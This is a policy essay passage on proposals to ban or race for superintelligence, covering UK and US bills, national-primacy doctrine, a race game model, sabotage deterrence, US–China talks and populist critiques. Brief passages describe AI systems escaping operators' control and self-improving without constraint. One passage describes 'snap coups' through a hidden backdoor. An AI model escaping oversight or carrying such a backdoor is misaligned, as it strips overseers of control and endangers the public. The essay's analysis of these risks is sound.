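In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated h at about eight months for language models. With a margin of a thousand, the cap would last about 80 months. Nobody knows the real margin, but any cap eventually fails without limits on research.

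ControlAI took a different route and wrote a British law. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains no numerical cap. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Since it would be too late to discover this after building one, the draft also covers "precursors":

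- Large suppliers of AI computing would keep a register of who uses it, how much and for what, and report suspected offences to the government.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.
- Letting AI systems conduct AI research without human approval at each important stage would be a crime in itself.
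- Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model while its developer was forbidden to watch.

Individuals who broke the main prohibition could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed. Ministers would also have to seek a worldwide ban, although the draft exempts work done wholly abroad.

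The draft casts doubt on Miotti's claim that a ban would not affect AI for defence and business. It presumes a "substantial risk" wherever a developer has materially improved one of the four skills, and a model that gets better at finding security flaws for defenders usually gets better at exploiting them too. Good intentions would be no defence against a charge of deliberately helping to develop superintelligence.

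The American bill defines superintelligence more broadly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. It covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That is closer to AGI, which some people think has already arrived. Trump has added to the confusion by renaming AI "super intelligence". According to Talking Points Memo, his executive order for now applies the new name to everything that federal law already calls AI.

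### Westminster and Washington in 2026

British parliamentarians had been asking for action for months, but often not for a ban. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* describes a ControlAI campaign in which more than 100 of them wanted tighter regulation. In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, one peer went further and urged the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Even the word "moratorium" can be ambiguous, since the Labour peer Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, also asks for safeguards so that development goes ahead only in a safe and controllable way.

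The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons on 8 September and told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Later that week more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in 20 of the two Houses, asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government rejected the approach. A different group of over 125 parliamentarians backs binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is not the same as backing a ban, according to PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

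Although the government would not back a ban, ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security, as Figueiredo (2026) noted in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further without the government's help.

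On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" at a summit of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in November 2027. The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* are human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. These are technocratic proposals, so the campaigners seem to have helped make concern about the danger respectable in Westminster without persuading the government of their remedy.

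In the United States, calls for a ban grew louder after Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, published a post on 22 November. An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's AI model, Claude. Wang wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that people could hardly expect to control an AI that improved itself without constraint. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him calling the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy".

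Wang asked the industry to depart from its "default path" but did not say how, and he did not call for a ban, a pause or a law. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down either. Wang was a little more specific the next day. In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted every developer to devote most of its computing power to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself.

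The demand for a ban came from politicians who read Wang's warning. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote on X that Congress could not wait until 2027 to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence". Her post did not introduce a bill, but the Sanders–Casar bill already existed. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) predicted "long odds" for it in a Republican Congress. Democrats had since won the midterms, but they take over only in January 2027, when every unpassed bill lapses and sponsors have to reintroduce them.

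### Could anyone enforce it?

Sceptics say a ban on software cannot work because people can write and copy programs anywhere. The chips used to train frontier models are easier to control, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them and one Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could control new supplies fairly well. It would have more trouble finding chips already sold, and it could do little about a dangerous model whose weights had leaked.

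Enforcement might also require the kind of surveillance that Bostrom described. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would not affect laptops, since that many chips cost several hundred thousand dollars new. ControlAI's inspectors could not enter private homes. The ban on research is harder to defend, because a better training method can begin as an idea on a whiteboard, and stopping it would mean monitoring what scientists write and share. As methods improve, inspectors would also have to look for ever smaller clusters. Prohibitionists hope that alignment researchers will finish their work before the surveillance becomes intolerable, but they cannot guarantee it.

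A treaty banning superintelligence must also deal with states that refuse to join. Miotti replies that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens every country, including the one that builds it, so there is no race to win. This should persuade governments that share his forecast, but a government that thinks it can control the system will see the ban as a rival's attempt to hold it back, and would treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is worried too and that giving up on diplomacy early is "a loser attitude". He may be right, and negotiators would lose little by trying. But a treaty that relies on bombing a nuclear power's data centres could cause the kind of catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

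### Bombs, clones and the 14-day rule

Supporters of a ban often point to earlier successes in restraining technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. A speaker in a Lords debate recorded by Westminster Brief cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified. Human cloning is closer to what prohibitionists want, because the restraint came before the technology. In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, and no case has been confirmed.

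The nuclear comparison is flawed partly because AI training is easier to hide. Making bomb fuel takes specialised plants that inspectors can recognise, whereas the same data centre can serve customers one week and train a banned model the next. AI can also make money for its owners, while nuclear weapons do not. And the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, but a ban on superintelligence could not allow such exceptions if even one superintelligence would be too dangerous.

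Human cloning was easy to give up because few people wanted it, most biologists opposed it, and a cloned child would have given no country an advantage. A ban like this could also survive a violation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies, despite broad agreement that nobody should. He went to prison, and other scientists largely continued to hold back. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could be catastrophic.

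A more unusual precedent came up in the Lords debate. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, long before anyone could. Britain made this limit law, and many other countries adopted it. The rule shows that a society can set a limit in advance and that other countries may copy it. But for three decades it hardly restricted researchers. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and five years later the main international society of stem-cell scientists dropped its blanket ban on going past 14 days.

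## National primacy: our state must get there first

People who believe in national primacy think somebody will win the race to superintelligence. They expect the winner to hold more power than any state in history, and they want it to be their own state. They disagree with Miotti, who answers countries that would refuse a ban by arguing that nobody can win, because superintelligence would defeat its makers too. Many of them would rather not race, but do so because they expect a rival to go ahead regardless and think a world run by that rival would be much worse than one run by their own state.

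### From a small lead to a new world order

Advocates of national primacy expect progress to speed up once AI systems learn to do AI research. The country that is slightly ahead at that moment will then pull away from the others, turn its lead into weapons that no rival can resist, and decide how the world is run. Bostrom called this position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.

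AI already does a growing share of the work of building AI. The argument requires it to do nearly all of that work, because any slow steps that remain would still limit progress. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers reply that AI would also relieve shortages of chips and energy by designing better chips and speeding up their production. It may do so, but a chip factory takes years to build, however good the chip's design.

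Supporters of national primacy also hold that any gap between the leader and the rest could only grow. This is true of the gap in capability, but not of the gap in time. If capability doubles every four months and the leader is six months ahead, its systems are 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes them 2^6, or 64, times as capable. But the follower is still only six months behind and will make the same progress six months later. So the lead is decisive only if the leader uses those six months to do something irreversible, such as stopping the follower. The gap would shrink if the follower stole the leader's methods.

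Amadori and colleagues suggest that the leader might use cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated swarms of drones, and defences against nuclear missiles. These would let it dominate a nuclear power only if they worked against almost every submarine and mobile launcher at the first attempt, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Factories would also have to produce the drones before the rival caught up. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not keep Stalin out of Eastern Europe or stop him from building a bomb. Believers can reply that the American arsenal was small and that a superintelligence would improve every kind of weapon at once. Nobody can test this in advance, but a government can be frightened without being convinced, because even a modest chance that a rival could disarm it is a serious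 threat.

The last step holds only if the winning state's government stays in power. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system, perhaps an engineer who has hidden a backdoor in it, overthrows the government. Citizens would then lose out even though their country had got there first.

All four steps depend on the winner being able to control what it builds. The dominance doctrine and the prohibitionists disagree on this point, and it is the weakest part of the doctrine's argument. The system must be able to overpower every other government yet remain under its operators' control. Racing makes this harder, because every month a country spends on testing gives its rival time to catch up.

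### Three American versions

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that became the best-known version of this argument. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible. Millions of copies of an AI researcher could then do a decade's work in a year, he argued, and a lead of a year or two might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and he wanted AI companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies. He held liberal democratic values and feared that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent, because nobody could rebel.

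Aschenbrenner admitted that nobody knew how to control systems much smarter than people. His solution was for the United States to build a comfortable lead, so that it could give up part of it to work on safety. This is reasonable, but it requires a leader willing to slow down while a rival catches up. In 2026 Trump cited the American lead as his reason for not slowing down.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, bases his case on duty rather than on the prospect of superintelligence. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that American engineers grew rich under their country's protection and owe it their help with its defence. They say too many engineers instead built apps for sharing photos and ordering food. Karp deplores refusals like Google's in 2018, when it gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage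 after its employees protested. He also values military strength and a shared national culture. Palantir sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, so his argument serves his business, though a democracy that needs weapons also needs people to make them. The harder problem for his argument is that engineers who refuse military work often doubt that the state will use it well, and an appeal to duty doesn't address that doubt.

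*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025 with the subtitle "Winning the Race", lists more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build data centres and extend American influence abroad. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It therefore calls for selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications, and it encourages developers to publish model weights. It also tells agencies to test frontier models for risks to national security. A country that comes second in this kind of race loses markets and influence but can try again the following year, whereas the loser of the race Aschenbrenner describes may never get another chance.

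### "Whoever wins SI wins"

Trump's language moved closer to Aschenbrenner's in 2026. In September he issued an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence", or SI, and he later called people who would not use the new term "THE ENEMY!", according to Talking Points Memo. Its commentary argues that the name shifts the debate from whether to build superintelligence to how to win the race, and makes "superintelligence is coming" sound less like a warning. The second point is more convincing, because officials in Washington were already talking about winning a race before the name changed.

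Trump rejected global standards at the UN in September. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that its "bad elements" needed careful management. Back in Washington, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump was open to "reasonable" rules if they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

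His policy on chips is hard to reconcile with a winner-takes-all race. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, under licence. Someone who expected the winner to rule the world would be unlikely to sell such good chips to the closest rival. The sales make more sense in the race the Action Plan describes, where the United States gains when Chinese companies depend on American chips. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

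National primacy can also lead to more rules. The Jakarta Post points out that governments become more willing to restrict AI, despite the economic cost, once they treat it as a national security issue. In the summer of 2026, for example, the Trump administration delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### China's official position

The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Companies do most of the work towards the state's targets. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have also had to ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values".

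Abroad, Chinese officials stress sovereignty and equality. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2023, asks AI suppliers to respect the laws of the countries they sell to, opposes exclusive blocs and calls for AI to stay under human control. In July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan came out, China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. It gives the UN the main role in setting rules and promises to help developing countries with infrastructure and training. The prime minister, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, perhaps based in Shanghai.

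Xi returned to the theme in July 2026. He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said that developing it should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran. He later proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

This position appeals to the many countries that have no frontier developer. Under the American plan they would be customers, while a UN body would give them a vote. But sovereignty in these documents protects governments, so a state that uses AI to watch its own citizens is exercising its sovereignty, and the Chinese proposals give those citizens no one to appeal to. Free models and cheap cloud services also win China customers, as the American export packages are meant to do for the United States.

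China's leaders clearly want their country to lead in AI. Unlike Trump, they don't say that whichever country leads will decide the world's order, but China is in second place, which gives them good reason not to say so.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has made AGI its goal, and Amadori and colleagues name Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, among the large firms that explicitly aim for superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, told officials to attach importance to what is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence". But the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot.

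The Chinese government's more detailed plans are mainly about using AI. Under its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, it aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Company spending also suggests less urgency in China than in the United States. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years, while Amazon expected to spend about $100 billion in that year alone.

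The trade in chips can support either view. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, and that it is probably many years behind. He has a reason to say that American policy is working. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably buy every good chip it could, while one that expected a longer race might prefer not to depend on its rival. Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad suggests that they, at least, want more computing power than they can get at home.

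There is good evidence that some Chinese companies are racing for AGI or superintelligence, but little evidence that the Chinese state is. A secret government programme is possible, and that could justify spying on China to find out, but the lack of evidence for a programme is not evidence that one exists. China's leaders could still decide to race, and an American president who says the winner takes everything gives them a reason to.

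### The race as a game

A simple model shows when holding back makes sense. Suppose a controlled victory is worth 10 points to the winner and 2 to the loser, and a lasting agreement not to build superintelligence is worth 6 to each. If both states race, each is equally likely to win. Whether one state races or both do, there is the same risk p that the system escapes control, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. The table gives the average results for a low and a high value of p. The points are invented, so only the comparisons matter.

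| What the two states do | Risk of disaster 10% | Risk of disaster 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 9 for the racer, 1.8 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 5.4 each | 3 each |

At a 10% risk, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing yields 9 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 5.4 instead of 1.8 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 5.4 each, less than the 6 they would have got under the agreement, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50% risk, a state that breaks the agreement gets 5 instead of 6, so restraint is stable once both trust it. Without trust they would still race, because holding back alone is the worst outcome. This is an assurance game, and some of the companies calling for a slower pace may also be in one. The prisoner's dilemma gives way to the assurance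 game at a risk of 40%, where the payoff from breaking the agreement, 10(1 − p), equals 6.

That figure depends heavily on the stakes. If winning were worth 7 and losing 5, as might be the case in a race for markets, the change would come at about 14%. So believing that the winner takes everything makes racing attractive at much higher risks, whether or not it is true. If instead disaster were worth −50, because extinction is far worse than defeat, the change would come at about 7%.

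Verification helps in both games, but in different ways. At a 50% risk, a state should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will, and inspections could give it that confidence. At a 10% risk, confidence is not enough, since even a state that fully trusts its rival gains by cheating. Inspectors would have to catch cheats early enough for the other side to join the race on equal terms. If they do so with probability v, cheating yields

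9(1 − v) + 5.4v

This falls below 6 only when v is more than about 83%.

Real states are not equal, and they may not agree about the risk. If one government puts the risk at 10% and the other at 50%, the first will race, and the second will then have to race too. A state that is well ahead may not want an agreement at all. If it had an 80% chance of winning, a race at a 10% risk would be worth about 7.6 to it, more than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint. This would help explain why Washington refuses global rules and Beijing asks for them, even if the two do not differ in principle.

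### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to punish a state that races, without a treaty or inspectors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that if one state tries to seize control of the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. The rivals might start by secretly spoiling training runs, then attack power and cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. Fear of sabotage should deter states from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already exists.

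*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes the kind of crash programme Aschenbrenner expected, because China would notice and respond. It recommends that states make clear how they would respond to particular acts, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

In the 10% game, sabotage would make deterrence much easier. If a state caught cheating ends up with the loser's 1.8 points instead of 5.4, rivals have to catch only about 42% of cheats. But this figure leaves out losses from any retaliation.

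It is also doubtful whether rivals could detect the work they were supposed to stop. A missile launch is visible from space, but automated research looks much like any other work in a data centre, and an important advance might need no extra chips. No clear line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. Companies now openly use AI to build its successors, and no state has bombed them in response. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under this plan a state would attack a country that had not attacked anyone. If the developer kept copies of its work elsewhere, sabotage might also delay it by only a few months.

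Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that a state that fears losing everything will consider sabotage even if nobody calls it a strategy. That is probably right, so governments have good reason to discuss what would provoke sabotage before one of them thinks another has done it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, as 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. When Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

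The United States and China used different terms. The White House said that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry also presented the talks as a path to global governance centred on the UN, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* notes, although Trump had just rejected any such arrangement.

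Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". A less specific account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says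 no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was not an attack. But Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to warn each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be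 close to the most that US-China relations allow.

None of this limits the race, which Bessent treats as a separate matter. The exchange of testing methods is the part most likely to affect the race, because governments that saw the same evidence of danger might estimate the risk similarly. 聯合新聞網 reported that the next round would be on 27 November.

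## Populists of left and right, labour and religious critics

Trump says that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Populists object that nobody has asked American voters whether they want to race for it, and that a few rich people are imposing AI on everyone else. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders told a rally-like "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026 that the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution. Bannon spoke directly after him and said that technology leaders have money and power but not the public's trust.

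The political scientist Cas Mudde calls populism a "thin" ideology. It sets an honest people against a corrupt elite, but populists have to take their views on almost everything else from other ideologies, usually socialism or nationalism. This helps explain how Sanders and Bannon could share a stage and make the same complaint while agreeing on very little about what to do.

The complaint is partly true, because the heads of a few companies do decide how fast AI advances, and none of them holds elected office. But "imposing" describes some uses of AI better than others. Hundreds of millions of people chose to use chatbots, while a clerk whose employer replaces her with software, or a household whose electricity bill rises because of data centres, had no such choice. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a Cornell University study of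 four large American power grids, which found that the extra energy costs in 2025 fell hardest on lower-income rural households.

### The left: who controls AI and who benefits

Sanders does not think AI is bad in itself. He told Hinton in November 2025 that it could personalise education, widen access to health care and help the move to cleaner energy. He doubted that investors such as Musk and Jeff Bezos would use it for any of this, because they "are not staying up at night worrying about working people". According to The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had in mind?* (2025), he thought the struggle was over "who controls it and who benefits from it".

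His Senate committee staff had set out his economic programme in a report a month earlier. They estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got that number by asking ChatGPT to assess occupations, so it deserves little weight, but his proposals do not depend on it. Sanders wants a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines, and shares and board seats for employees. He is also open to public ownership. In August 2025 he supported the Trump administration's plan to take a stake in the chipmaker Intel in return for subsidies.

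In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres across the country. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, says Congress cannot leave such decisions to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs". The moratorium has no end date and would stay in force until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends it, according to the text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. W.Media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026) says that law would have to make AI safe, give workers a share of the gains, and protect communities and the environment.

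The cleverest part of the bill is that the moratorium is open-ended. When Congress fails to agree on AI, companies carry on building. Under the moratorium a deadlock would stop them, so they would have a reason to lobby for a law instead of against one. They would also have a reason to lobby for a weak one, and the bill doesn't specify who would judge whether the law was good enough. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing either chamber.

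Trade unions can influence AI more directly, by refusing to work. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or treating a machine's output as a writer's work. But unions do not all want the same thing. In Illinois, negotiations over a bill on data centres' use of water and energy broke down in the autumn of 2026. Environmental campaigners blamed proposals from organised labour as well as from the industry, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). One dispute was over whether data centres could run diesel generators to stay online. Unions are probably split because electricians and pipefitters get work from building data centres, while office workers may lose their jobs to AI.

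### The right: nation, family and town

Right-wing populists borrow from nationalism and social conservatism. In Chung and Steele's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, Bannon defines populism as "the manifestation of the sovereign will of the people." He traces its revival to the financial crisis of 2008, when the government rescued Goldman Sachs, his former employer, and nobody was held accountable for the collapse. His father sold shares he had held for decades. Bannon distrusts AI companies for the same reason, because he sees insiders taking risks that ordinary families pay for.

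He calls the result "technofeudalism". The left-wing Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis popularised the word in a 2023 book, which argues that the owners of digital platforms collect rent from everyone who depends on them, much as lords did from peasants. Bannon combines this critique with nationalism. He wants to end exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove all Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories. On the same day, Sanders said he hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. The two men differ sharply over dealing with China, and it is hard to see how inspectors could verify such a treaty if the countries stopped exchanging knowledge.

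Hawley's proposals concern families and jobs more than China. In 2025, he and Democratic co-sponsors introduced bills to keep companion chatbots away from minors and to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. Both bills are modest. Reporting layoffs would not save jobs, but it would give Congress more reliable data than the figures from ChatGPT.

Humans First, a group that campaigns for an "America First AI policy", has organised local protests against data centres. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reports accusations that the group is "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign, aligned with the left. The evidence Axios gives is thin. Liberals with anti-Trump signs turned up at the group's protests, as one would expect for a cause that most people in both parties support.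 Its spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that Trump's movement had always tried to convert people. His claim that the president will come round to the views of his base also has little support, since people close to the administration told Axios that the group has no influence there.

Hawley and Bannon belong to what The American Conservative calls the Skeptics, the first of its three camps on the right. Many of them remember how globalisation emptied factory towns and expect AI to do the same faster. The camp also includes governors with more conventional careers, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The techno-optimists oppose them and are the smallest camp, but they have the most money and the best access to the White House. Most elected Republicans are in the third camp. They favour business, dislike regulation and usually side with the techno-optimists, but make minor concessions.

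Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, behaved as this account would predict. In September 2026 he said he supported guardrails but that companies, not Congress, should police safety, because a moratorium would let China win. That week the House was due to vote on a Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to shield households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. Such a law addresses voters' complaints about their bills while leaving the companies free to build.

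The political centre can move further when enough voters are angry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, after Bannon and other populists had campaigned against the ban. But The American Conservative argues that the sceptics lack a coherent positive vision and are embarrassed by questions about labour. A Republican who wants to save jobs from automation soon has to consider taxing companies or strengthening unions, which his party has opposed for decades.

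### The New York moratorium

Democrats have a matching split, most visibly in New York. In May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist, said she was not talking about "a flat-out moratorium" on data centres. In June the state legislature passed a 12-month moratorium on permits anyway, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. In July Hochul ordered a one-year pause, the first statewide pause to take effect, and made it a centrepiece of her re-election campaign.

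Hochul's pause is narrower than the legislature's. It covers facilities that can draw at least 50 megawatts, enough for more than 45,000 homes, while the legislature's bill starts at 20 megawatts. The bill would also make data centres produce their own energy, some of it from renewable sources. Hochul says they must bring their own power or pay a premium. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her version, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The companies would prefer the milder of two restrictions whether or not they wrote it.

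The deeper difference is between setting a price for data centres and keeping a veto over them. Hochul has suggested that developers pay host communities $1 million per megawatt, and says that only communities that want a data centre would get one. The largest proposal in the state, in East Fishkill, would have drawn 1,000 megawatts, so its developer would have owed $1 billion. Industry estimates for a site that size, including chips, range from about $35 billion to $60 billion. The payment would add 2–3% to that cost, which might win over a town council but would hardly slow the industry. East Fishkill's board voted for a three-year moratorium instead. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports that Ocasio-Cortez praised this "bottom-up approach" at a campaign stop with Hochul.

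State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who leads the campaign for the bill, originally wanted a three-year statewide moratorium. She also sponsored a bill to make AI platforms warn users that their output may be wrong, after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against her and other legislators. Hochul vetoed it in November. Technology companies had lobbied against it, but her stated objection, that it covered artistic work and might breach free-speech protections, is serious. Days later she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots. WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) reports that she had earlier launched Empire AI, a state-backed research effort with its own supercomputer. In early December the stricter moratorium was being sent to her, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go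 Far Enough*, and she had until the end of the year to decide.

Early campaigners for a data-centre moratorium in New Mexico now worry that newer supporters will weaken it. When Representative Micaela Lara Cadena and three colleagues proposed a moratorium in July, other legislators told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor supported one, as did a committee chairman who had backed Project Jupiter, a huge data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. In KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026), Lara Cadena accuses such converts of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". The chairman says he listened to his constituents, and both accounts may be true.

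### *Magnifica humanitas* and the Catholic argument

On 25 May 2026 the Vatican published *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He chose the date deliberately. Two days after his election in 2025, he had told the cardinals that he took his name partly from Leo XIII, who had responded to the first industrial revolution, because AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

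*Rerum Novarum* can sound populist. Leo XIII complained that a small number of very rich men had laid on the labouring poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". He defended workers' associations and a wage that a family could live on. But he also defended private property and said it was a great mistake to think that rich and poor are natural enemies.

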